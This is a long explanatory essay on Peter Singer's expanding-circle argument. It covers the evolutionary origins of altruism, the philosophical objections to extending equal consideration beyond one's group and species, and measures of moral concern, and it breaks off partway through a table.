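# The expanding circle: whether reasoning extends evolved values beyond their original function

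## What is the expanding-circle argument, and what did altruism evolve to do?

The expanding-circle argument is the claim that reasoning pushes moral concern beyond the relatives and small groups in which it evolved. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the argument its standard form in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. Natural selection explains fairly easily why people would include their family or tribe. It is harder to explain why many people now include all of humanity, and some include animals.

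The expanding-circle argument starts from the claim that humans inherited from their pre-human ancestors a readiness to help kin, those who help them, and perhaps fellow members of a group. They also inherited an ability to reason, which selection favoured because it helped them find food and avoid danger. People who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "it benefits me" persuades nobody else, so they come to offer disinterested justifications, which others can accept because they do not rest on the speaker's own advantage. Once people reason like this, Singer argues, they can find no good ground for stopping at the border of their own society, or even of their own species. The process ends in equal consideration of interests, the principle that similar interests count equally, whoever has them, and it includes every creature able to feel pleasure or pain.

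The argument starts from a piece of biology, an account of what help for others originally did for the helper.

### Help for relatives

Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it benefits another and disadvantages the one who does it, whatever the motive. A blackbird that calls out when a hawk flies over warns the flock but makes itself easier to find. Birds that kept quiet should live longer and leave more young, so the caller's genes ought to disappear. Charles Darwin saw the same difficulty in humans, observing in a passage of *The Descent of Man* (1871) that Singer quotes that a man ready to die before betraying his comrades "would often leave no offspring to inherit his noble nature". He proposed that early humans, as their powers of reasoning grew, learned that help tends to bring help in return, and that the tribe's praise and blame encouraged virtue further. In this account, reasoning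 contributes only by helping people discover what benefits them.

The modern solution counts genes instead of individuals. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, defined a quantity that he named inclusive fitness. It adds the effect of an act on the actor's own reproduction to its effect on the reproduction of relatives, with each relative's share scaled down according to how distant the relation is. From this comes Hamilton's rule. Selection favours a gene for helping when

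r × B > C

Here C is the cost to the helper and B the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring, and r is their relatedness, roughly the share of genes they have in common by descent. A child has half of a parent's genes, so r is 1/2, and if C is 1, B must be more than 2. Hamilton gave the same figure for full siblings, and more than 4 for half-brothers. For a first cousin r is 1/8, so B must be more than 8. For a stranger r is close to zero, and no ordinary benefit is large enough.

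Suppose a gene leads its bearer to give up one child so that a sister can raise three extra children. The sister has an even chance of carrying the same gene, so the expected gain is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, against a loss of 1, and the gene spreads. If the sister raised only one extra child, the gain would be 0.5 and the gene would become rarer. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is rumoured to have said in a pub that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Hamilton contested the quip, according to The Conversation's *Origins of altruism*. Under Hamilton's rule, dying for two brothers would only break even.

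This is kin altruism, evolved help for relatives, and field observations fit it loosely. Adult zebras live in family groups and defend any calf in the herd. Wildebeest interbreed more with other groups, so a given calf is probably unrelated to them, and adults do not defend calves this way. A male langur monkey that takes over a group of females kills the infants there, which are not his, and their mothers then become fertile again sooner. But a female chimpanzee with many breeding years ahead of her may die for a single child, though she would probably pass on more of her genes by surviving and having others. Singer, who collects these cases, concludes only that animals act roughly as if they knew what fraction of their genes they share with others.

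### Help that comes back

Monkeys also groom unrelated monkeys. Trivers (1971) proposed a model for such cases in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*. In it, selection favours help because the recipient is likely to return it, and works against cheaters, who take help without returning it. He applied the model to cleaning partnerships between species, warning calls in birds, and human behaviour.

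Singer illustrates reciprocal rescue with numbers. A swimmer in trouble has a 50 percent chance of drowning alone and a 5 percent chance if somebody dives in, and the rescuer runs the same 5 percent risk. Someone who makes one rescue and later receives one survives both episodes about 90 percent of the time, against 50 percent for someone who needs a rescue and gets none. The example assumes that the rescuer will one day need saving. If the chance of ever needing help is below about 11 percent, making the rescue lowers the rescuer's overall chance of survival, even when repayment is certain.

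Repayment is also uncertain. In a population of cheats, the first animal to groom a stranger wastes its time. Helping benefits the helper only when enough others are what Singer calls "grudgers", who help everyone except those who have refused to help them. He suggests that a small, closely related group might have enough of them. Reciprocity also requires animals to remember who helped and who refused. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment on flycatchers, small birds that nest in pairs and will attack an owl. Of 32 pairs, 30 attacked the owl near neighbours that had helped them before, two stayed at their own nest, and none went to neighbours that had not helped.

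Trivers thought that friendship, gratitude, sympathy, trust and some kinds of guilt evolved to regulate reciprocal exchange. Fairness may have begun this way too. If one person spends an hour picking lice out of another's hair and gets ten careless minutes back, someone has to judge whether that is enough.

### Help for the group

Biologists dispute whether selection also works on whole groups, an idea that goes back to Darwin. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains, altruists do worse than selfish members of their own group, but groups full of altruists outlast groups full of egoists. However, selfish members or immigrants can outbreed the altruists before the group benefits. Singer allows group selection a small role, provided that groups stay apart, and he notes that hostility to outsiders would help keep them apart. On this account, altruism within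 groups may have evolved alongside hostility to outsiders. Such hostility is common in social animals. In one series of experiments, putting an unfamiliar rhesus monkey into an established group provoked much more aggression than crowding the group or reducing its food.

The dispute has since spread to kin selection itself, which Nowak et al. (2010) attacked in a section on the "rise and fall" of inclusive fitness. The expanding-circle argument does not depend on the outcome, because it needs only the premise that evolved concern was narrow, which all the rival theories predict. They also predict something like the morality people profess. Singer cites the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's list of those to whom Victorians thought they owed kindness: parents, spouse and children first, then other kin, benefactors and friends, then neighbours and fellow-countrymen, then people of one's own race,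 and finally human beings generally, "in proportion to their affinity to ourselves".

### What help is for and what helpers want

Evolutionary explanations of altruism don't imply that people are secretly selfish. The evolutionary function of a trait is the effect on reproduction for which selection favoured it, and the trait's bearer need not want that effect or know about it. A mother who sits up with a sick child wants the child to get well, not to spread her genes, and people who adopt can love a child who carries none of theirs. Hamilton wrote only that organisms would *appear* to be attempting to maximize their inclusive fitness. Richard Dawkins's phrase "the selfish gene" can mislead here, since genes have no motives. The philosopher Mary Midgley remarked that we would sooner call a man who thought only of his descendants in five centuries crazy than selfish.

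Selection can favour real concern for others over calculated help, because real concern works better. Singer imagines two early humans facing a sabertooth cat. If both run, the cat catches one of them. If both stand and fight, they win nine times in ten, and one of them dies the tenth time. If only one runs, he escapes and the other dies. Two egoists will both run, since running is better for each whatever the other does, and one of them dies at the first attack. Two friends who care about each other will stand and fight, and on average they last ten attacks. The example depends on altruists being able to recognize one another and shun pretenders, which is often difficult. Where they can, a friend's welfare becomes a final value, something a person wants for its own sake, because wanting it that way had reproductive benefits.

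### Lecky, Wilson and the occasion of the book

The idea that moral concern widens is older than this biology. Singer's epigraph comes from *History of European Morals* by the nineteenth-century historian W. E. H. Lecky, who wrote that different ages share no moral standard, only "a unity of tendency". In Lecky's account, benevolence at first extends to the family, and then the circle expands to include a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity, and finally animals. Lecky's passage describes this widening but doesn't explain it, and Singer's book proposes a cause.

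Singer wrote *The Expanding Circle* in response to *Sociobiology* (1975), in which the Harvard zoologist Edward O. Wilson set out to explain all social behaviour, including that of humans, by its biological basis. Wilson wrote in his opening paragraph that the theory of natural selection must explain ethics "at all depths", and he suggested in the last chapter that the time had perhaps come to take the subject out of philosophers' hands for a while. Singer calls this the takeover bid. Most of Singer's colleagues thought it too absurd to answer, but he thought Wilson was right about the origins of ethics and wrong about what followed from them. Wilson read and annotated a draft of Singer's book.

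In his later book *On Human Nature*, Wilson derived three values from biology: the survival of the human gene pool, diversity within it, and universal human rights. He based the last on the fact that mammals, unlike ants, strive for reproductive success as individuals. Singer objects that no such fact can establish a value. Biology may tell a utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, that a programme of job quotas would produce less happiness than she had supposed. She may then drop the quotas, but she has no reason to drop her utilitarianism, because facts about consequences don't determine which consequences are worth having. Biology can also cast doubt on a moral belief by revealing where it came from, and Singer welcomes this use of science.

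Sociobiologists made a second claim, about what people are able to do, which a philosopher could not dismiss as a confusion of fact with value. The biologist Garrett Hardin held that altruism can exist only on a small scale and within intimate groups. Dawkins wrote that universal love and the welfare of the species "simply do not make evolutionary sense". *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) discusses current versions of this view, which it calls evoconservatism. They hold that a psychology that evolved for cooperation inside competing groups will resist any widening of the circle. The paper reports the reply that, if this were the full explanation, the abolition of slavery and the animal rights movement should not have happened. These changes show that human nature is more flexible than evoconservatives suppose, but they leave open whether reasoning or something else widened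 the circle.

### The case of contraception

Singer replies to Dawkins that people constantly do things that make no evolutionary sense. The central function of sexual desire is reproduction, yet millions of people have sex while taking care not to have children, and wealthy couples who could easily rear ten children rarely do. He takes this as proof "that reason can master our genes".

He considers two objections. The first is that people who use contraception will leave fewer descendants, so the practice will eventually die out. This assumes that genes largely determine who uses contraception. Upbringing and education are likelier causes, and anyone with a minimal capacity for thought may see the point of contraception in the right circumstances. Selection is unlikely to remove that capacity.

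His second objection is much better. Selection produced a desire for sex that is distinct from any desire for children, so people could learn to satisfy one without the other. Concern for kin has no such separation, because people want their children's welfare directly, and far more strongly than they want the welfare of strangers. Singer concedes that the objection calls for caution, and that nobody really knows how far people can overcome the limits evolution set on altruism.

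Singer could have conceded more. Contraception shows that people need not serve the function of a desire once they understand it, but using it doesn't require anyone to change what they want. A parent who is to weigh a stranger's child equally with her own must change what she wants, or at least act against what she wants most. An example from earlier in Singer's book counts against him here. The strongly socialist founders of the Israeli kibbutzim, which were collective farms, housed children apart from their parents and scorned couples who spent most of their time together. When hunger and attack no longer threatened the settlements, the families drifted back together.

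Blood donation is better evidence for Singer's argument, because donors want to help strangers. When he was writing, Britain's transfusion service drew on more than a million unpaid donors a year, who got no priority when they needed blood themselves and never learned who had received theirs. The social scientist Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors why they had first given, and fewer than 2 percent gave a reason that looked self-interested. As Singer acknowledges, people flatter themselves in such answers, and 94 percent of the population did not donate. Giving a pint of blood is also a small sacrifice compared with what parents do for their children every week. Still, donors were helping strangers on a national scale with no prospect of return, which neither kin altruism nor reciprocity explains.

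So some human concern has moved beyond its original function. It is less clear whether reasoning extended the older attachments or replaced them, and Singer's text supports both answers. In one chapter, he describes reasoning creatures extending the altruistic impulses they once kept for kin and group to a wider circle. In the next, he supposes that every moral principle except equal consideration of interests might turn out to have a debunking explanation, biological or cultural, and that nothing else would be left once these principles were "cleared away", though he immediately asks whether such a drastic conclusion could be right. On the first account, a mother's love for her child grows to include others, while the second requires her to give up the idea that this love has a special claim on her.

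## How is reasoning supposed to carry concern past the group?

Evolved help reaches relatives, likely partners and perhaps fellow members of a group. Singer explains how people get from there to strangers in the fourth chapter of *The Expanding Circle*. He admits that the account is speculative, since "ideas leave no fossils", and claims only that it is coherent and fits the evidence. The argument has six steps:

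1. Reasoning can lead people to conclusions that they neither foresaw nor wanted.
2. Once social animals can reason and talk, their friendly and hostile responses to one another become judgments, and others can ask for the reasons behind them.
3. Within a group, a reason must be disinterested, so that the group as a whole can accept it.
4. The only disinterested principle with a rational basis is equal consideration of interests.
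5. "Because it is my society" is no better as a reason than "because it is me", so equal consideration extends to every society.
6. "Because it is my species" is no better either, and the circle can stop only where the capacity to feel stops.

### Counting and the escalator

Singer compares beginning to reason with "stepping onto an escalator that leads upward and out of sight", and his model is arithmetic. If four hunters go into a thicket and three come out, baboons reportedly stay away because they can tell that somebody is still inside. With more hunters, they lose track. Early humans who could count a little better presumably survived a little more often, which explains why humans count but not what came later. People who count learn to add and subtract. People who share out nuts learn to divide, and they discover fractions when the nuts don't divide evenly. Measuring land leads to geometry,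 and somebody who tries to work out the long side of a right-angled triangle will sooner or later run into the square root of 2, which no fraction equals.

The proof of that last fact is a good example of reasoning whose conclusion people cannot refuse. Suppose some fraction p/q, in its lowest terms, equals √2. Then p² = 2q², so p² is even, and p must be even. Write p as 2k. Then 4k² = 2q², so q² = 2k², and q is even. But if p and q are both even, the fraction was not in its lowest terms. Anyone who follows the steps has to give up the supposition, whatever their upbringing or wishes. Singer's own example is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who came upon a copy of Euclid's *Elements* open at the 47th theorem and swore that it was impossible. He then traced the proof back, theorem by theorem, until he reached axioms he could not reject.

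Singer suggests that ethics developed in a parallel way. Selection explains why people can reason, and the logic of the subject explains the conclusions they reached. This is a good reply to the objection that a capacity selected for finding food can only serve to find food. But the analogy requires ethics to have something like axioms. The 47th theorem is Pythagoras' theorem, and Euclid's proof relies on his postulate about parallel lines. Nineteenth-century mathematicians found that they could deny this postulate without contradiction, and in the geometries that result the theorem is false. Someone who reasons as correctly as Hobbes did, but from different axioms, will therefore reach different conclusions. So Singer needs either a contradiction as clear as the one in the proof that √2 is irrational or a starting point that every reasoner shares.

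### Growls, customs and judgments

A dog can growl at one stranger and greet the next without having to explain why, but a human who judges two apparently identical cases differently has to say what distinguishes them. Singer thinks that responses such as growls and licks turned into ethical judgments when people began to ask one another "Why did you do that?" He leaves open how large the change was, since some philosophers hold that moral judgments are still only refined growls and licks.

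Singer places a long age of custom between the growl and modern argument. Following a custom already takes some reasoning, because people have to link present events to past ones and decide whether an old rule covers a new case. English common-law judges still work like this, arguing from precedent even when they lean towards the verdict they think best. Eventually someone like Socrates questions the customs themselves, and contact with other peoples makes this more likely. Herodotus tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers. He then asked some Indians, who did eat theirs, what payment would persuade them to burn the bodies. Both groups refused. Singer notes that people often conclude from such stories that everyone ought to follow the customs of their own society, but the stories don't imply this.

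Singer's remarks on custom cause trouble for his argument. He writes that customs are impartial between individuals "in form at least", yet may oppress whole groups, such as women or the poor, who often accept this as proper. So asking for reasons doesn't by itself produce equality, even inside the group. A society can apply its rules to everyone, give reasons for them, win nearly everybody's agreement, and still count some members' interests for very little.

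### The dispute over nuts

Suppose a member of a tribe says that she may take the nuts others have gathered but that no one may take hers. The others ask why the two cases differ. She can't reply that she gains in the first case and loses in the second, because nobody else has any reason to accept that. She might say instead that her prowess as a warrior earns her a bigger share. By that rule, anyone with equal prowess may take as many nuts, and she must accept fewer when her own skills decline. A cynic will point out that she would argue for the gatherers if she were one, but Singer thinks even an insincere appeal to a general rule gives other people something to argue with.

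The warrior's answer meets one standard of disinterestedness and fails another. Her rule is general, since it names nobody and applies to whoever fits the description. But Singer also writes that the reason must be "equally acceptable to all", and the old and the weak have no cause to find this rule as acceptable as she does. Generality is easy to achieve, since almost anyone can phrase a privilege as a general rule. Equal acceptability is much more demanding, and much closer to equal consideration of interests. Singer's argument needs equal acceptability, but the need to justify oneself to one's neighbours supports only generality.

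### From disinterested reasons to equal consideration

Singer next extends disinterestedness into equal consideration of interests. He takes his method of weighing interests from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare of Oxford, who revived it. The person deciding imagines living the lives of everyone affected, one after another, and asks which decision he would then prefer.

In Singer's example, he has a dinner appointment with three friends when his father phones to say he is ill in bed. Singer gives no figures, but suppose each friend would regret his absence by 2 units, he would lose 3 units of enjoyment, and his father would be disappointed by 12 units. Going to the dinner would then prevent 3 × 2 + 3 = 9 units of loss and visiting his father would prevent 12, so he should visit his father. Being his father adds nothing to the 12 units, so if an acquaintance would have been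 disappointed by 13, he should have visited the acquaintance instead.

This method treats the gains and losses of different people as though one person had them all in turn. Baertschi's *L'impartialité et le point de vue moral* (2016) quotes Bernard Williams's complaint that utilitarians attend to individual persons no more than an analyst of national oil consumption attends to individual tanks. A person may sensibly accept a painful month for a pleasant year later in her own life, but it is less clear that she must accept it so that somebody else can have the year. Someone who looks at a decision from everyone's side might therefore want an outcome that each person could accept, even if total welfare is lower.

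So Singer has to show that no other disinterested principle will do, and he tries to eliminate the alternatives, starting with egoism. He says the version that would suit him best is that everyone ought to further Peter Singer's interests, but others are unlikely to accept it. Another version tells everyone to pursue their own interests because everyone will then be better off, as followers of Adam Smith claim about markets. This treats self-interest as a means to the good of all, so it still rests on equal consideration. A third version tells everyone to pursue their own interests whatever the consequences. It is disinterested and free of contradiction, and Singer allows that someone could hold it and be unmoved by any objection.

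He therefore asks what could support it. If it expresses only a preference, it should be counted along with everybody else's preferences. If its defender claims that it is true regardless of what anyone prefers, Singer answers with the philosopher J. L. Mackie's argument that objective values would be "utterly different from anything else in the universe" and that nobody has explained how they could give people reasons to act. Singer uses the same two replies against absolute rules, such as never lying or never killing an innocent person, and against justice and human rights as independent principles. He concludes that equal consideration "alone remains a rational basis for ethics".

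But the same two replies work against equal consideration. If "similar interests count equally" expresses only a preference, it has no authority over how to weigh other preferences, and if it is a truth, then there are moral truths. Singer gave up the argument for this reason in the afterword to the 2011 edition. He wrote that saying one's own interests are one set among many is a description, but saying they are no more important than anyone else's is a normative claim, which a person who denies that normative claims can be true cannot assert. He added that even people who grant the claim need not agree that the right act is the one that satisfies most preferences. Someone may hold that it is always wrong to push a stranger to his death, however many lives this would save and even if one of them is her own, and Singer thinks she is mistaken but not favouring herself.

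If there are moral truths, as Singer now thinks more likely, equal consideration may be one of them, but so may the rules he dismissed. He lists W. D. Ross among the philosophers who believed in moral truths, and Ross thought it self-evident that people have duties to keep promises and repay kindness as well as to do good. A truth that parents owe more to their own children would be no stranger than a truth that they don't. So Singer could no longer use the elimination argument to avoid comparing these principles on their merits.

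### From one society to all of them

Up to this point the argument concerns people who live together. Singer acknowledges that many codes are disinterested within a society and nowhere else. Leviticus allows the Israelites to buy slaves from the nations round about and leave them to their sons, but forbids them to treat fellow Israelites in this way. An Israelite could defend the code disinterestedly to other Israelites, Singer remarks, but hardly to Canaanites. To get beyond such codes he sets out two claims which, he says, reasoning beings will not hold together:

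1. Someone who calls her own act right and another person's wrong must give some reason other than that hers benefits her, her kin or her village while the other's benefits him, his kin or his village.
2. Someone can call her own act right and another person's wrong merely because hers benefits her society and the other's benefits his.

The proof about √2 worked because the same fraction had to be both in its lowest terms and not in its lowest terms. Here the first claim is about persons, families and villages, and the second is about societies, so someone can hold both without contradiction. She still needs a reason for treating the cases differently. A patriot who can say only "because it is ours" has no answer to the villager who says the same about his village. But she may have a better reason, perhaps that fellow citizens maintain laws and institutions together. Without one, she is being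 arbitrary, which is a fault in reasoning but not a contradiction.

A defender of loyalty can also reject the second claim altogether. She can say that everyone may favour their own society, so that Athenians may favour Athens and Spartans may favour Sparta, and neither does wrong. Written out, her rule is:

For every person a and every society s, if a belongs to s, then a may favour s.

The rule contains no names and no "my". It permits a Spartan to do whatever it permits an Athenian in the same position to do, and applying it to any person and society leads to no contradiction.

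Philosophers call reasons of this kind, such as "my daughter is in pain", agent-relative. Buckland, in *Skorupski and Broome on the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, describes them as containing an indexical relation (one that people express with words like "my") between the agent and the object of moral concern. Agent-neutral reasons, such as "somebody is in pain", contain no such relation.

Baertschi distinguishes universality from impartiality, two ideas that Singer conflates. Universality requires that a reason for one person to act be a reason for everyone, while impartiality requires that a reason to help one person be a reason to help anyone. A rule that lets all parents favour their own children is universal but not impartial. Baertschi quotes John Cottingham's 1986 point that a defender of partiality may be ready to prescribe that every parent in a similar situation favour their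 own child.

Singer himself accepts a rule of this form inside a society. He writes that ethical systems everywhere recognize special obligations to kin and neighbours, but within a framework that gives one person's obligations to kin no more weight than another's. If obligations to family fit into such a framework, obligations to country could too. Singer can reply that special obligations are just an efficient way to serve everyone. Parents usually know what their own children need, and Hare thought children would probably do worse if mothers cared equally about all the children in the world.

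Baertschi tests this reply with a fire in which a father can save either his own child or his neighbour's five. The father is the person best placed to save any of them, so he can't justify choosing his own child on grounds of efficiency, and impartial concern would require him to save the five. Baertschi objects that a parent's love is partial in its reasons as well as its results, so a father who told his son "I saved you out of philanthropy" would have misunderstood that love.

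Still, a rule that permits loyalty isn't justified just because it applies to everyone. "Everyone may favour their own race" is equally universal and consistent, so we can't use consistency to distinguish a parent's love from racism. Anyone who defends partiality has to say which relations matter and why. Such a rule also leaves open how much favour is acceptable. Singer (2004) cites NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, in which the allies only bombed from the air. They lost nobody in combat, while about 300 Kosovar, 209 Serb and three Chinese civilians died. "Each country may put its own soldiers first" does not settle whether it may do so when that many civilians die as a result.

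Partial rules can also defeat their own purpose. Suppose each of two parents can give either 1 unit of benefit to their own child or 2 units to the other's. Each child gets 1 unit if both parents favour their own, but 2 if both help the other's. Derek Parfit called such cases Parents' Dilemmas. They give partial people a reason to bargain with outsiders, though the parents here would still be doing so for the sake of their own children.

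### Why answer to people outside the group?

In the dispute over nuts, a reason has to satisfy the people listening, and outsiders aren't among them. Singer raises this objection himself. A group often does better by ignoring other groups' interests, so public justification should require only fairness among members, who might even be expected to reject any justification that gives outsiders equal weight. He replies that this overlooks the escalator. The practice of disinterested defence begins in the needs of group life, but among reasoning beings it "takes on a logic of its own" and goes past the group.

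Whether reasoning carries concern past the group depends on why the reasons people gave each other had to be disinterested. Perhaps they had to be disinterested to persuade their hearers. The circle would then grow as trade, war or treaties brought outsiders into the conversation, but it would include only those able to demand a reason. Concern might reach foreigners, but never animals. Or perhaps nobody's interests count for more merely because of whose they are, and people discovered this while arguing with their neighbours. Outsiders would then count whether or not they could complain. But that is the principle Singer set out to establish, and the need to persuade one's neighbours explains at most how people came across it.

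The philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view might help him part of the way. She holds that values are intersubjective, rather than subjective or objective, and that they depend on the structure of relations between persons. On this view, an Athenian who burns down a Megarian's house has entered into a relation with him and may well owe him a reason, though the Megarian has no voice in Athens. The same might hold for anyone a person's actions affect, including people well outside the tribe. The Megarian's interests wouldn't obviously count equally with a neighbour's, because the Athenian has a different relation to his neighbour.

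### The personal and the impersonal standpoint

When Singer withdrew the elimination argument, he turned to Sidgwick for examples of what moral truths might look like. Sidgwick's axiom of fairness says that if conduct is right for one person and wrong for another, the cases must differ in some way other than involving different people. The rule "Everyone may favour their own society" satisfies this axiom. Sidgwick's axiom of universal good says that each person must give anyone else's good as much weight as their own, unless it is smaller when viewed impartially, or harder to know or attain. This axiom rules out favouring one's own society, except as a means to the good of all. A person could accept fairness and doubt universal good without making an error in reasoning.

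In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) avoided asking where the moral faculty came from, which he thought had perhaps taken up too much of modern moralists' attention. He assumed that in any circumstances there is something right or reasonable to do, and that people can know it. Singer (1981) tried to derive what Sidgwick had taken as an axiom from an account of morality's origins. Sidgwick admitted that his own argument fails against an egoist who refuses to take up what he called the point of view of the universe.

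Others doubt that anybody could live from that point of view. Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, argues that Sidgwick's impartiality separates the justification of conduct from the dispositions that make up a person's moral identity. Nakul Krishna, whom *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* quotes, complains that in utilitarian theory "the fact that I'm me has been declared, right at the outset, irrelevant". Singer says nearly this when he writes that justifying one's actions to the group means taking up a perspective from which it is unimportant that I am I and you are you.

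The philosopher Thomas Nagel moved from a position close to Singer's to one that allows for Krishna's complaint. Singer's notes cite Nagel's first book, *The Possibility of Altruism*, for the idea that reason leads people to see that their own interests count for no more than others'. According to *Nagel's Internalism*, this early theory held that a genuine value gives everyone a reason to promote it, for others as well as for themselves. Nagel based this partly on each person's ability to see herself as one person among many. If he was right, Sparta's good would give Athenians a reason to promote it too, and a reason that applied only to Spartans would not be a real one.

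In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel (1979) later recognized both agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. The badness of pain is agent-neutral, since it gives a reason to relieve the pain no matter whose it is. Agent-relative reasons come from individual autonomy and from deontology, the part of morality that forbids certain acts even when they would do more good than harm. Nagel (1986) warned against reducing all values to a single, maximally detached account.

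Nagel's later view supports Singer more on who counts morally than on how much each person counts. People who see themselves as one among many can recognize that a stranger's pain is bad and gives them a reason to act. They may also have commitments that give them reasons other people don't share. The moral circle can therefore include everyone without each person having to give everyone equal weight. Reflection on the impersonal standpoint makes a good case against ignoring foreigners but a much weaker one against caring more about one's friends.

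### What reasoning asks of groups and of individuals

Singer limits his claim about where reason leads "us" to people choosing a morality for their group. He treats what it is rational for any one person to do as a separate question. In the next chapter, he concedes that someone can make self-interest her overriding principle and use impartial arguments in public only to impress others. She is a hypocrite, but she isn't inconsistent, because the same principle guides both what she says and what she does.

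Singer replies that most people have too much sympathy for others, and too many ties to their community, to be comfortable living like this. He adds that many people dislike a gap between what they profess and what they do, and that people who pursue only their own pleasure tend not to find it, though he grants that this last point doesn't hold for everyone. These are psychological generalizations, and none of them shows that the hypocrite reasons badly. Singer concludes that reason draws people outward on the collective level but is "less compelling" on the individual level.

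It then matters which group is reasoning. If it is a single society, members need to satisfy only one another, and foreigners are again excluded. If it is humanity as a whole, each society is in the position of an individual within a tribe. A government can then behave like Singer's hypocrite, appealing to impartial principles in international negotiations and pursuing the national interest everywhere else, so what Singer concedes about individuals would apply to governments as well.

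### Where the circle stops

Singer thinks the reasoning that extends concern beyond one's own society also extends it beyond one's own species. Equal consideration means that similar interests count equally, such as a human's and a mouse's interests in avoiding pain. It still allows the two to be treated differently, since humans have interests in ideas, education and future plans that mice cannot have. Singer limits this concern to sentient beings, those able to suffer from or enjoy anything. Imagining himself in the position of a tree or a mountain, he writes, "yields a perfect blank". Quarrying the mountain may be wrong because people lose the view and animals lose their habitat, but nothing anyone does can matter to the mountain, so including it in the principle gives the same results as leaving it out.

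This follows if morality counts only interests, meaning what can matter to the being itself. Singer allows that he may fail to understand only because he, like earlier humans, can't see past the limits of his own time.

The American conservationist Aldo Leopold (1949) also thought that ethics widens over time, and he extended it beyond sentient beings. His example is Odysseus, who came home from Troy and hanged a dozen slave-girls on one rope. The Greeks saw no question of right and wrong in this, because the girls were property. Leopold observed that land is still property in this sense, and he proposed a "land ethic" that would turn humans from conquerors of the land-community into its "plain member and citizen", with respect for their fellow-members and for the community as such. His test of right action is whether a thing tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the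 biotic community". He thought profit was a poor basis for conservation because most species bring in none. In *The Land Ethic*, he doubted that people could sell, eat or otherwise use more than 5 percent of the 22,000 higher plants and animals native to Wisconsin.

Leopold holds that an ethic originates in the tendency of interdependent individuals to evolve ways of co-operating, so a being counts because it belongs to the community, whereas Singer counts a being because it can feel. If introduced goats were stripping an island of its native flowers, Leopold's rule would favour removing the goats. Singer would have to weigh their suffering against the interests of other sentient creatures, and the flowers themselves would not count.

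*Environmental Ethics* reports the standard objection to Leopold, that he derives an "ought" from an "is". Humans may well be members of the biotic community, but it doesn't follow that they ought to preserve it. Singer makes the same objection to Wilson's attempt to find values in biology. But *Environmental Ethics* also describes philosophers who argue that every living thing has a good of its own and therefore deserves respect or consideration. A tree, for example, does better with water even though it feels nothing. Singer's thought experiment can't refute them, because imagining oneself as the tree reveals only what the tree feels.

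Singer also noticed that his own boundary is hard to apply to oysters and still simpler animals, because it is doubtful whether they feel anything. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, starts from doubts of this kind. In Examining Ethics' *Jeff Sebo* (2025), an interview about his book *The Moral Circle*, he proposes that people ask whether a being might matter instead of whether it does. If there is a realistic, non-negligible chance that it matters, he argues, people should give it at least a little consideration when their decisions affect it.

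Sebo distinguishes uncertainty about values from uncertainty about facts. People disagree about whether a being needs sentience, consciousness or the ability to pursue goals to matter for its own sake, and about which beings have these features. Researchers can make some progress on the facts with what Sebo calls the marker method. They identify the behaviour and anatomy that accompany conscious experience in humans, and look for the same signs in other animals. They check whether an animal nurses its wounds, whether painkillers affect it as they affect people, and whether it will put up with pain to get something else it wants. No such finding proves the animal is conscious, but each can raise the probability a little.

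Sebo's proposal widens Singer's circle in two ways. It includes insects because they may be sentient, and it may include plants because sentience may turn out to be the wrong test. He thinks animals, plants, fungi, microscopic organisms and AI systems might all have a non-negligible chance of mattering morally.

Some critics accept caution about facts but not about values, because they think ethics only expresses a person's deepest commitments and so leaves nothing to be wrong about. Sebo replies that people can be unsure what their deepest commitments are. Caution then means allowing for the views they may hold once they have more information and have resolved the contradictions in their values. This gives people who expect their views to change a reason for caution, but it gives little reason to someone confident that further thought would leave her circle of concern unchanged.

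The other difficulty is the number of beings involved, which the interviewer puts at septillions. If each of a septillion (10²⁴) beings counted for only a trillionth as much as a human, together they would count for as much as a trillion humans, over a hundred times the number now alive. So a little consideration for each being could outweigh all human interests, if people added it up as Singer's principle requires. Sebo grants that the number is overwhelmingly vast, but answers that people can develop tools for considering so many beings sustainably. To build those tools, people would have to decide how much weight to give a small chance that a being matters. Singer's principle doesn't determine that weight, because it compares interests already known to exist.

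## Has moral concern widened over time?

Whether moral concern has widened depends on where one starts and whom one counts, though Lecky and Singer both took the widening as known. It is impressive if one starts in 1750 and counts enslaved people, women and religious minorities, but it may not be if one starts in ancient Greece and also counts gods, dead ancestors and chickens.

### What counts as widening

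*Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) defines a community's moral circle as having expanded if a number of beings that got less than full moral consideration at an earlier time now get more. The definition covers giving more weight to beings already in the circle as well as including new ones. A wife gaining the right to own property therefore counts, though nobody had thought she was outside the circle. The definition also leaves open whether a change was for the better, so someone who thinks it silly to care about rivers can still agree that a community that starts caring about them has expanded its circle.

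A community can add some beings while it drops others. Anthis and Paez therefore distinguish gross expansion, which counts only the beings added, from net expansion, which subtracts the beings dropped. Net expansion depends on whether we count groups or individuals. Anthis and Paez imagine a society that stops caring about group A, which has 1,000 members, and starts caring about groups B and C, which have 100 each. Its circle has grown by one group (2 − 1) but shrunk by 800 individuals (1,000 − 200). The familiar story of moral progress lists groups rather than individuals, and usually includes only the groups that gained.

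Anthis and Paez also distinguish the moral circle people report from the one reflected in their choices. For example, someone who eats bacon every morning may sincerely say that pigs matter.

### How psychologists measure the circle

The usual tool for measuring the reported circle is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, first published in 2016. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018), in *Moral expansiveness short form*, describe how it works. Participants sort 30 entities into four zones. The inner circle is for those whose welfare they feel obliged to ensure, and each entity there scores 3. The outer circle is for moderate concern and scores 2, and the fringes are for minimal concern without any obligation and score 1. Anything outside the boundary scores 0, so the total runs from 0 to 90. American adults recruited online gave these averages:

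| Category | Entities rated | Average (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | family member, close friend, partner | 2.90 |
| In-group | fellow citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 2.06 |
| Revered people | charity worker, national leader, soldier | 1.90 |
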